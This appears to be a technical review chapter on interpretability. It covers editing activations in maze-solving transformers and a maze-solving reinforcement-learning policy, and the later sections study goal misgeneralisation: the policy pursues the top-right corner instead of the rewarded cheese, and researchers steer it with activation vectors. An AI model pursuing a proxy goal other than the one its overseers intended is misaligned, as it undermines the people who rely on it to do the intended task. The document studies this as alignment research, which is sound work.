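An edit changes one feature of the autoencoder and puts the resulting vector back into the network:

ĥ' = ĥ + (f_new − f_old)·d.

Here ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual stream, f is the strength of the feature and d is its direction. Replacing the residual stream with the unedited reconstruction did not affect the networks' behaviour, so any change in behaviour comes from the edit. Spies and colleagues added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small sample of mazes, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made additions at every semicolon because a connection missing from the list has no semicolon of its own.

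They tested 200 mazes per connection and counted only those that the network had solved correctly before the edit. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved as if the connection had been added or removed. The two networks compare as follows:

| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding | learned | rotary |
| Accuracy at solving mazes | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| First-layer heads that gather connections | 3 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
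| Features per connection | 2, one of them shared | 1 |
| Adding a connection | worked in 35% of cases | more successful than removing |
| Removing a connection | never worked | less successful than adding |

We can learn little from Stan's failures about whether removal is possible. The researchers tested removal by giving the network a list with an extra connection and trying to cancel it. Stan cannot handle lists with more connections than those it was trained on, so it failed on these inputs regardless of the edit. The evidence that adding connections is easier than removing them therefore comes from Terry.

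Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible reason is that the edit leaves the list unchanged. After a removal, the two cells are still next to each other in the list, and later layers might recover the connection from them, whereas nothing in the list directly contradicts an added feature. Repeating the removal in several layers would help test this. In Othello-GPT, erasing a disc worked even better than flipping one, so removal isn't always the harder edit.

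Stan fails when the list contains an extra connection, but when the researchers add one to its activations instead, it succeeds 35% of the time. Its trouble with longer lists must therefore come partly from reading them, not only from finding a path through a maze with more openings. In the researchers' wider set of networks, only those with rotary encodings could solve any mazes with longer lists than in training.

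Setting every added feature to 10 usually worked less well than setting each one to a value measured for that feature.

Sparse autoencoders were almost useless for editing Davis and colleagues' chess network, perhaps because too few features were active at once to represent every piece. But a semicolon in a maze list has only one connection to represent, and the maze autoencoders averaged 21 active features in Terry and 28 in Stan. Spies and colleagues used labels to choose which feature to edit, so their method is not fully unsupervised.

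### Why the earlier edits may have failed

Spies and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the kind of mixed representation they found in Stan. The earlier networks also used learned positional encodings. If a connection depends on its own feature and on a general semicolon feature, a supervised probe may combine the two into one direction:

w = c + k·g,

where c is the direction of the connection, g is that of the semicolon feature, and k is how much of it the probe includes. Adding a·w strengthens the connection by a, as intended, but also changes the semicolon feature by a·k. Later layers may need that feature for something else, such as recognising where one connection ends. The researchers think that the shared feature arises because Stan doesn't fully separate the maze from information about position.

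This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in token position as well as type of direction. The 2023 study probed for the map at the token that opens the path, while the 2024 study made its edits at the semicolons. If later layers look up connections at the semicolons, editing a copy of the map elsewhere might have no effect, even with a perfect direction.

A direct test would be to train linear probes on the semicolons in both Stan and Terry and add the probes' weight vectors there. These edits should fail in Stan and work in Terry if mixing is the problem, but work in both if the problem was the choice of token. The link to positional encoding also rests on a close study of only one network of each type, and Stan has twice as many heads as Terry.

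### Accurate probes with unstable directions

Even for a single network, different training runs of a probe can give different directions. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found this in a network of 27 million parameters that solves 30 × 30 mazes. It receives the maze as a grid of walls and free cells, not as a list of connections, and marks the path on the grid. The network keeps two sets of activations, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, and updates them repeatedly:

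z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x),
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L),

where x represents the maze. The low-level state changes twice for each change in the high-level one. The network's answer comes from the high-level state.

Linear probes on the final high-level state identified walls with 100% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the walls are in the input. They identified cells on the shortest path with 98.8% accuracy. Another probe predicted whether the network's answer was a valid path from start to goal, and its accuracy rose from 84.6% at the first step to 95.7% at the last.

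Much of that rise comes from the network getting better at mazes. About 25% of its answers were valid at the first step and about 92% at the last, so always predicting the more common outcome would have been right about 75% of the time at the first step and 92% at the last. By Garg's formula, the probe recovered about 38% of the headroom at the first step and 43% at the last.

Rodrigues and Kang then trained each probe five times on the same network, with different random seeds and different splits of the mazes. They compared the weight vectors by cosine similarity, which averages about 0.035 in size for random directions. These are some of the results for the last step, from probes they trained separately for this comparison:

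| Target | Accuracy, high-level state | Agreement | Accuracy, low-level state | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0% | 0.79 | 100.0% | 0.84 |
| On the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 89.8% | 0.34 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

The probes for walls made no errors, but their directions in the high-level state were typically about 38 degrees apart. The directions of the probes for dead ends were no more alike than random ones, even though these probes were over 80% accurate.

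Two probes can give the same answers but point in different directions. Suppose the activations h hardly vary along a direction u. Then u·h is nearly the same for every input, so the vectors w and w + u give the same answers once the constant b is adjusted. Either vector works for reading a fact, but adding w + u to the activations to edit it also moves them along u, a direction in which they normally hardly vary. When probes for the same fact differ this much in direction, the effects of an edit along any one of them may depend on the training run.

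The researchers also removed probe directions from the activations:

z' = z − (z·w)w,

with w scaled to length 1. The effects on the network's answers were small and comparable to those of removing random directions. By contrast, replacing the whole low-level state with that of another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth step onward. The network clearly uses this state, but removing one direction doesn't do much damage.

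Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. For walls, the test may be too weak to support this. The network adds the maze to its input again at every low-level update, so it can restore wall information that the researchers have just removed. Rodrigues and Kang also only removed directions and did not try to write in a different maze, whereas researchers tested Othello-GPT by writing in a different board state.

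Sparse autoencoders didn't isolate the important features either. When Rodrigues and Kang removed the 50 most active features, the share of valid paths fell by 2.99 points, compared with 3.35 when they removed 50 random ones. However, they ranked features only by how active they were, whereas Spies and colleagues had used labels to find the feature for each connection.

### A language model in a grid

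Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model, as it moved through grids written as text. On 11 × 11 grids, their nonlinear probe identified the contents of cells with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions on average. The linear probe could not have succeeded however the model encoded the grid. It received the activations and a cell's coordinates side by side and could only add their contributions, so changing the activations shifted its scores equally for every cell. Its failure therefore does not support the researchers' conclusion that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. Patching a single layer at the probed tokens had no effect on the model's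 moves.

### Directions from averages

Researchers can avoid the instability of probe weights by using the difference between average activations instead. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did this in *World Modeling in Transformers*, with a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The streets are the same in every example, unlike the mazes in the maze solvers' training data, so the network can store the map in its weights and has to track only where the taxi is and where it is going.

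For each of 4,516 intersections, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between average activations. These directions identified the taxi's position better than linear probes did. At the best layer, 99.6% of intersections could be recognised with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the directions could steer the network, the researchers used them to change the encoded position to an intersection next to the goal, then checked whether the network's next turn led to the goal. The edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, but this is a lenient measure because one success was enough for an intersection to count.

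They found the direction of travel in a similar way, sorting routes into 16 groups by the compass bearing of the goal and averaging the activations in each group. The resulting directions lie roughly on a circle. When the researchers set the activations to a chosen bearing, the taxi's route over the next 12 moves differed from that bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the circle, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant goals. The network therefore uses separate directions for where the taxi is and where it is heading, and researchers can steer it with either.

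## A maze-solving policy: where the goal is stored

The network in this section sees a picture of a maze and moves a mouse through it one step at a time. Unlike maze-solving transformers, which receive their target as a token and write out a path to it, this network learned what to aim for only from rewards for reaching a piece of cheese. In new mazes, the mouse often heads for the corner where the cheese was during training. Researchers found activations halfway through the network that track the cheese, and they could often redirect the mouse by changing just one of them.

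### A mouse that learned with the cheese in one corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network on a modified version of Maze, a game from the Procgen suite of randomly generated video games. In the original game, the cheese can be anywhere, but the researchers kept it in the top-right corner during training. They then tested the network on mazes with the cheese in random places. The mouse ignored the cheese and found its way to the top-right corner. The idea for this kind of test came from Hubinger in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the game under the name Cheese in the Corner.

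Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that got stuck or moved at random would also earn little reward, so their formal definition has to separate the two cases. It compares two explanations of a path τ through the environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), summed over possible goals R,
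p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), summed over fixed rules of behaviour d.

Here η is the weight that each goal or rule gets in advance. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device. The researchers checked the definition on simulated paths in a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, −log p was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation was far more probable. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. Computing these sums quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in the maze game the researchers diagnosed goal misgeneralisation by watching where the mouse went.

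In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied one of 15 networks from this project, the one trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The networks differ in where the cheese could appear during training, from only the top-right square to anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares. Langosco and colleagues found that a larger region made the mouse better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, though it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The 5 × 5 network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

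At each step, the network receives a 64 × 64 colour picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current picture. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The game grid has 25 × 25 squares, and extra walls fill the space around smaller mazes. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

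The size of the training region affects what a network has to represent. If the cheese is always on the same corner square, a network can collect every reward without detecting the cheese. With a 5 × 5 region, it can go to the corner first but then has to find the cheese within the region. The networks trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, while the 5 × 5 network often did. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a cheese detector that forms in the corner should also respond to cheese elsewhere.

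### Predicting where the mouse will go

Mini and colleagues first asked whether features of the maze predict which target the mouse reaches. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the top-right corner. In the other mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse has no choice to make. They also left out mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

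They then fitted a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe for a yes-or-no fact but takes measurements of the maze as its input instead of activations. After testing 11 measurements, they settled on three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A larger value of any of these made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. Accuracy on held-out mazes depended on which distances the regression used:

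| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

By Garg's formula, the three distances recover 38% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy is somewhat below 100%, because the mouse's moves are random draws from the network's probabilities. A probe that predicts from the activations whether the mouse will go for the cheese would have to beat the regression's 82.4% before we could learn much about the network from its accuracy.

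The distance from the cheese to the corner is the most important of the three. Cheese near the corner resembles the training mazes, so it makes sense that the mouse pursues it more often. The effect of the number of steps to the cheese is harder to interpret, because the outcome measured was whether the mouse reached the cheese, and a longer route leaves more chances for a wrong turn. But Mini and colleagues give an example of two mazes in which only the number of steps differs, and the mouse is much less likely to turn towards the cheese when the route is longer.

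The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a more surprising predictor, because only the walking distance should matter to an efficient agent. The evidence is weak for Mini and colleagues' conclusion that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. The two distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and dropping the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, dropping it did not lower accuracy at all. The researchers also repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each. The other two distances had the expected negative sign in all 13, but the coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was zero or positive in four.

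Mini and colleagues interpret the regression as evidence that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. Its choices are certainly not arbitrary, but a network with a single score that combined closeness to the cheese with closeness to the corner could produce the same statistics. There may also be more than two goals, since in some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at the activations.

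### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers examined the activations about halfway through the network, which form 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. They displayed each channel as a coloured grid and moved the cheese around the maze. In 11 of the 128 channels, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. Channel 55 is the clearest example, with values of around 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere.

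A trained probe would have been less useful here, because the cheese is visible in the input. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained linear probes on a related network for the same game. Each probe predicted whether one particular square contained cheese, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any. Its F1 score was already 99.88% after the first convolutional layer, before the network could have computed anything about routes or goals. The score stayed near 100% at the main points along the convolutional part of the network, then fell to 68% in the first fully connected layer, where always answering "cheese" would score 67%. Because the scores are nearly perfect at so many points, they don't show where the network uses the cheese to choose a move.

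Inspecting channels can suggest an edit, but it relies on the network using a format that people can recognise. A cheese detector could be spread over many channels, none of which looks like a map of the cheese. In Oozeer and colleagues' network, it took 16 separate combinations of channels to account for 90% of the variation in the probe's weights. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of an agent that collects several objects, found no specialised channels of this kind.

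A single cell in a channel is still a direction in activation space. If we list all 32,768 activations as one vector h, then the direction for cell k is a vector e_k with a 1 in position k and zeros everywhere else. Setting that activation to a value c means computing

h' = h + (c − h_k)·e_k.

This is the usual directional intervention, except that the strength c − h_k depends on the activation's current value. For example, if the activation is −0.2 and the researcher sets it to 5.5, the strength is 5.7. Channel 55 provides 256 directions, one for each location on its grid. Each has a nonzero weight on only one activation, whereas most probe directions have nonzero weights on many.

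### Swapping in activations from another maze

Inspecting the 11 channels shows that they track the cheese, but not that the network uses them to locate it. Mini and colleagues tested this by replacing the channels' values with those from a second maze, leaving the other 117 channels unchanged. If the 11 channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ.

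Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese location stored in these channels. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else that affects its choices.

The 40% is harder to interpret, because even a perfect swap would often leave the action the same. The two cheese locations may lie in the same direction from the decision square, or the mouse may have been heading for the corner anyway. Researchers could compare the 40% with how often the action changes when they move the real cheese to the second location. The original cheese may also still influence the network through the other 117 channels.

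A second test included a control with 11 other channels chosen at random. For each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all the squares where the mouse could stand:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

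As expected, moving the cheese increased the effect for the cheese-tracking channels, from 0.88% to 1.26%, but not for the random ones. By this measure, though, about 70% of the effect occurs even when the location stays the same. The researchers acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts. Averaging over every square probably hides part of the effect, because a corridor usually has only one sensible way to go, whichever target the mouse is heading for.

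### Moving the target with one activation

If these channels carry the cheese's location to later layers, writing a false location into one of them should redirect the mouse. At every step, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and then ran the rest of the network. They left the maze image, the weights and the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. They also steered the mouse with difference vectors, which change many activations at once.

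The cell for a given target was chosen by stretching the channel's 16 × 16 grid over the game's 25 × 25 grid. The channel is coarser than the maze because the network has halved the resolution of its 64 × 64 input twice by that point. Each cell covers 25/16, or about 1.56, maze squares in each direction. For example, the twelfth cell from the left spans 17.2 to 18.75 squares from the left edge, which includes parts of the 18th and 19th columns. Because one cell can't always single out one square, the edit is better described as targeting a small area.

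In several mazes, the mouse went to the area the edit targeted instead of the real cheese. In others, it ignored the edit and went towards the top-right corner, much as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores real cheese. The researchers had tuned the edit's strength by hand on one maze. At 5.5, the activation is about nine times as large as the one real cheese produces, so the edit does more than imitate cheese in a new place.

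A further check suggests that the channel's positive peak is what matters. The researchers replaced all of channel 55 with −0.2, except for a high value at the false target. The mouse responded much as it did when they changed only one cell, though it was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero reduced cheese-seeking only slightly, which fits the finding that ten other channels also track the cheese.

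### Measuring a redirected route

To score the edits, Mini and colleagues measured how much probability the network gives to the direct route to the target. If the route has t steps and the network gives the correct action at each one the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_t, the score is

P = (p₁·p₂·…·p_t)^(1/t).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which the researchers call the normalised path probability. Without the root, distant targets would get low scores just for being distant. Suppose the mouse has to take 20 steps and the network gives each correct action a probability of 0.9. The probability of taking the whole route without a mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, but the normalised score is 0.9. A five-step route with the same action probabilities would also score 0.9, although the probability of completing it without a mistake is about 0.59.

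The score can hide a wrong turn at a fork. If the network gives 0.99 to the correct action on 19 steps but only 0.05 at the one fork that matters, the mouse will follow the direct route about 4% of the time. The normalised score is still

(0.99¹⁹ × 0.05)^(1/20) ≈ 0.85.

A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the mouse usually reaches the target. The score also counts only the direct route, so a mouse that takes a wrong turn, comes back and reaches the target gets no credit for recovering. The score works best for comparing different edits on the same routes.

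### How far the control reaches

For this comparison, Mini and colleagues used 100 mazes and tried every free square in each one as a target. They removed the cheese to reduce variation, which also meant there was no real target competing with the edit. They compared the unedited network, an edit to channel 55, edits to several channels at once, and real cheese placed on the target square.

On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when channel 55 was edited and 0.695 when all 11 channels were edited. On a 20-step route, a rise from 0.647 to 0.695 would make the mouse about four times as likely to complete the route without a mistake. That probability would still be below one in a thousand, so neither edit comes close to controlling the mouse reliably over long distances.

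The 11-channel edit worked better than the one-channel edit, but not because it was larger. The researchers set the chosen cell to +5.5 in the one-channel edit and to +1.0 in each channel of the 11-channel edit. If all the cells start near zero, the edit vectors have lengths of about 5.5 and √11 ≈ 3.3, respectively. The 11-channel edit also beat stronger edits to channel 55 alone. Activating several channels at the same location evidently influences later layers more than setting one channel to an extreme value.

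Control weakened with distance from the top-right path, the direct route from the mouse's starting square to the top-right corner. With an edit to seven of the channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 for targets on that path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. Scores for distant targets were also lower without the edit, and the edit improved the average at every distance. So an edit in the lower right of the maze can make the mouse more likely to go there without overcoming its tendency to head for the corner. Scores also fell as mazes got larger.

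Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that other, unidentified parts of the network also respond to the cheese. This is plausible, since they found the 11 channels by eye and at only one layer. But the edits may have imitated cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a patch of moderate values with a different shape in each channel, while the edit puts the same number in one cell of each. To separate these explanations, researchers could copy the 11 channels' activations from a run with real cheese on the target into a run without cheese. If the mouse still responded less than it does to real cheese, the difference would have to come from outside those channels.

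Real cheese is also the fairest standard for judging the edits. The mouse often doesn't go to real cheese that is far from the corner, so an edit with exactly the same effect as moving the cheese there would fail in the same mazes. Some of the limits on control therefore come from the policy the network learned.

### Where the corner comes in

Channel 55 responds to cheese far from the corner, even though cheese never appeared that far away in training. The network therefore detects the cheese even when the mouse ignores it, so the mistake must come from how later layers use that information.

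*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines those later layers in the same network. It starts with two mazes that differ by one piece of wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse must go up in one maze and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between the two. In other mazes, too, their sum tended to be high when the route to the cheese led up. The same was true of channel 73 when the route led right, and of channel 21 when it led down or left.

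When the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, a sum above 30 in channel 121 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports that when the cheese was elsewhere, such channels often indicated the route to the top-right corner instead. In a sample of 1,000 of these mazes where channel 121 was high, the mouse still went up in 95%, although this usually took it away from the cheese.

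Changing the values of channel 121 confirmed that it contributes to the mistake. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the edit raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%, a difference of more than five times its standard error. The mouse still failed in almost half the mazes, so other channels must also push it the wrong way. The study suggests that many channels each favour a direction and that the final layers add up their contributions, which would explain why the mouse's choice changes gradually with several distances. The preference for the corner would have to enter where the cheese channels in the middle of the network feed into these direction channels, but nobody has yet traced that connection.

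Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also observed a maze agent that consistently moved towards the top-right corner, even without a goal there. The study of channel 121 offers an untested guess about the origin of this preference. The mouse may have learned to go to the corner first and to find the cheese later, and training may have stopped once it reached the cheese almost every time, before the corner habit had disappeared.

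*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides indirect support for this guess. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then trained 96 of them on a second target. After the second stage, features of the first target still attracted the agents when they chose between two objects, even if the second target lacked those features. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. However, Brown and Young changed the target between stages, while Langosco's mouse had the same reward throughout. A direct test would run saved copies of the mouse's network from different points in training and check whether the mouse starts going to the corner before the channels that track the cheese appear.

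## A maze-solving policy: adding and subtracting activation differences

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse with difference vectors, which they computed by running the network on two nearly identical mazes. Subtracting their "cheese vector" makes the mouse ignore the cheese, and adding their "top-right vector" draws it to the top-right corner. Adding the cheese vector, however, has no measurable effect, and neither does subtracting the top-right vector. The researchers computed the cheese vector before they edited single channels, and they found channel 55 while looking through the channels that the vector changes.

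### The cheese vector

Let A(m, c, s) be the activations halfway through the network for maze m, with the cheese at c and the mouse on square s. If there is no cheese, we write ∅ in place of c. The cheese vector is

v = A(m, c, start) − A(m, ∅, start).

It comes from the layer with the 11 cheese-tracking channels, so it has 32,768 entries. In both runs, the mouse is on its starting square in the bottom-left corner. The researchers then let the mouse move and edit the activations on every square:

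A′(m, c, s) = A(m, c, s) + α·v.

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector and setting it to +1 adds it. The vector stays the same throughout the maze.

Turner, who supervised the project, illustrates the subtraction with a network that has only two activations. We can extend the example to the action probabilities, with invented numbers:

1. Run the network on the maze with the cheese. Suppose the activations are (1, 3).
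2. Run it on the same maze without the cheese. Suppose they are (0, 2).
3. Subtract to get the cheese vector, (1, 1).
4. Put the cheese back and move the mouse to the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Suppose the activations there are (2, 1).
5. Subtract the cheese vector, which leaves (1, 0).
6. Run the rest of the network. Suppose it scores "left", towards the cheese, by adding the two activations, and always gives "up", towards the corner, a score of 2. Before the edit, left scored 3 and up scored 2, so the softmax function gave left a probability of 73%. After the edit, left scores 1 and its probability is 27%.

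On the starting square, the result of the subtraction is guaranteed, because

A(m, c, start) − v = A(m, ∅, start).

When the mouse is on its starting square, subtracting v makes the network do exactly what it would do without the cheese, so the edit is a real test only once the mouse has moved. Even then, part of its success follows from the design of the network, because each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. If the cheese is far enough from both the starting square and the mouse's current square that no activation depends on both the cheese and the mouse, the cheese changes the activations by the same amount for both mouse positions, and subtracting v removes its effect completely. At shorter distances, the cancellation is only approximate.

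### Results in 100 mazes

In 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues measured the probability that the policy would take the action leading to the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to the action leading to the corner. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of heading for the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005. Adding the vector had no measurable effect. The other values of α that the researchers tried made little difference.

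As a control, they added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. In the one maze they show, this made the mouse move incoherently instead of sending it to the corner. The size of the cheese vector therefore doesn't explain its effect, although a count over the same 100 mazes would be stronger evidence than one example.

Turner then tried the method on the other 14 networks, which were trained with different cheese regions. He had predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would visibly work on at least seven. It worked on all the networks that ever go out of their way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the 2 × 2 network, which rarely does. With the 14 × 14 network, the edited mouse weakly avoided the cheese instead of ignoring it, perhaps because the edit was too strong. These judgements come from looking at maps of the mouse's behaviour, not from a score.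 Outside this family of networks, difference vectors had weaker effects on an agent that collects several keys and a gem.

### The top-right vector

Turner looked for another vector because a colleague doubted that the method would work for anything besides cheese. Another member of the team, Peli Grietzer, had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when it could reach a square closer to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner therefore took a maze m and made a copy m′ with an extra corridor leading to that corner. The top-right vector is

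u = A(m′, c, start) − A(m, c, start).

The cheese and the mouse are in the same places in both mazes. (The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper has the two mazes the other way round and leaves the cheese out of one of them, but their appendix and Turner's own account agree on the order given here.)

In one maze, the unedited mouse settled in a dead end on the right-hand side, well below the corner. With u added, it went all the way to the top right. Over the 100 mazes, adding the vector raised the probability of the action leading to the corner, but subtracting it did not lower that probability. The two vectors therefore have opposite asymmetries:

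| Vector | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | much less cheese-seeking | no measurable effect |
| Top-right | no measurable effect | more corner-seeking |

Turner varied the strength of the top-right vector in one maze. It had a minor effect at half strength and a large one at full strength. The mouse still behaved sensibly at 10 times full strength, but at 20 times it tended to go down or left wherever it was. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, and Turner could not explain why.

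### Why each vector works in only one direction

Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, which counted against the researchers' first guess that the vector represented a general motivation to find cheese. Grietzer suggested instead that it carries information to the later layers that there is cheese at one particular place. Subtracting the vector would remove that information, while adding it would repeat something the network has already detected.

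The same explanation works for the top-right vector if it represents an open path to the corner. Adding it would make the network respond as if there were such a path. Subtracting it would have little effect because the network had not detected such a path.

The definitions of the vectors support this explanation. With the mouse on its starting square and no cheese in the maze, adding the cheese vector gives

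A(m, ∅, start) + v = A(m, c, start),

so the mouse must behave as if the cheese were there. Subtracting the top-right vector in maze m′ must likewise make the mouse behave as if the extra corridor were closed. The asymmetries therefore depend partly on which maze of each pair the researchers edited. They tested the cheese vector in mazes with cheese, and the top-right vector in mazes without the extra corridor. The edits that worked moved the activations towards those of the other maze in the pair. The edits that failed moved them further away, to values that perhaps no real maze would produce.

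This still doesn't explain why moving the activations further away has no effect. The network can respond to unnaturally strong signals, since the edit to channel 55 used about nine times the normal value and worked better than weaker edits. Adding the cheese vector to the 6 × 6 network increased cheese-seeking in at least one maze, although the two networks otherwise responded very similarly. So the failure of addition may be specific to the 5 × 5 network.

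The next layers contain ReLU functions, so once a signal is at or below zero, lowering it further changes nothing. That might explain why subtracting the top-right vector fails, but it is a less natural explanation for why adding the cheese vector fails, because ReLU passes on positive values of any size. Researchers could investigate this by gradually increasing α and recording the layer at which the network stops responding, but Mini and colleagues report no such test.

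The way the researchers measured the effects may also contribute. In half of the mazes, the action leading to the cheese already had a probability of at least 0.81, so adding the cheese vector could raise it by at most 0.19. In those mazes, subtracting the top-right vector could lower the probability of the action leading to the corner by at most 0.19. However, Turner also mapped the mouse's behaviour on every square of two mazes after subtracting the top-right vector and saw almost no change, so these limits at the decision square are not the whole explanation.

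### Transfer to other mazes

Grietzer's explanation predicts that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place, whereas a vector representing a general motivation should work in any maze. The researchers subtracted one maze's vector in another maze with different walls but the same cheese position, and the mouse ignored the cheese. The same vector did nothing in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, though it often worked if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Two maze squares correspond to about 1.3 cells of a channel, so the activations for nearby cheese positions probably overlap.

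The top-right vector is less tied to one maze. When Turner computed it in one maze and added it in another, the mouse went to the top-right corner. In a third maze, it made the mouse tend to go up and then right, though the mouse didn't quite reach the corner. But the top-right corner is in roughly the same place in many large mazes, so these results don't show that the vector works independently of location.

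One of Turner's failed transfers suggests that location matters. He computed the vector in a small maze and added it in a large one, where it drew the mouse to the middle instead of the top-right corner. A small maze sits in the centre of the picture, so its top-right corner is near the middle of a large maze. The vector may therefore have represented a path to that part of the picture. This is only one example, but researchers could easily repeat it with small mazes of different sizes and check whether the mouse's destination shifts to match.

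### Applying both vectors

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right, so the two effects did not cancel. Turner describes the effects as roughly additive. If f is any output of the network, such as the score of one action, exact additivity would mean that

f(h + u − v) − f(h) = [f(h + u) − f(h)] + [f(h − v) − f(h)].

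The researchers judged the combination from pictures and did not report how much the two sides differ. They were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere with each other, because the network had not been trained to handle such edits. But the two vectors may hardly overlap at the edited layer, since the cheese vector mainly changes activations near the cheese and the top-right vector mainly changes those near the corner.

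Combining the two edits is also an easy test because both favour the same route. A mouse that ignores the cheese usually heads for the top-right corner anyway. A harder test would be to add the top-right vector while writing false cheese away from that corner, so that the edits pull the mouse in different directions.

### A changed goal or undetected cheese

Mini and colleagues describe their edits as changing the mouse's goals, but the cheese vector may simply stop the network from detecting cheese at one place. To compare subtracting the vector with really removing the cheese, they drew an arrow on every square of the maze:

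(P(right) − P(left), P(up) − P(down)).

In two of the mazes they show, the arrows were almost identical in the two conditions, but in a third they differed. The researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is a good approximation of what the edit does, but not a complete description. Matching arrows also don't guarantee matching probabilities, because a zero-length arrow could mean that the mouse stays put or that it is equally likely to go left or right.

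The transfer tests are better evidence against a change of goal. A mouse that no longer pursued cheese should ignore it everywhere, but subtracting the vector for one position has no effect on cheese far from that position. The simplest explanation is that the mouse would still go to the cheese if the network detected it.

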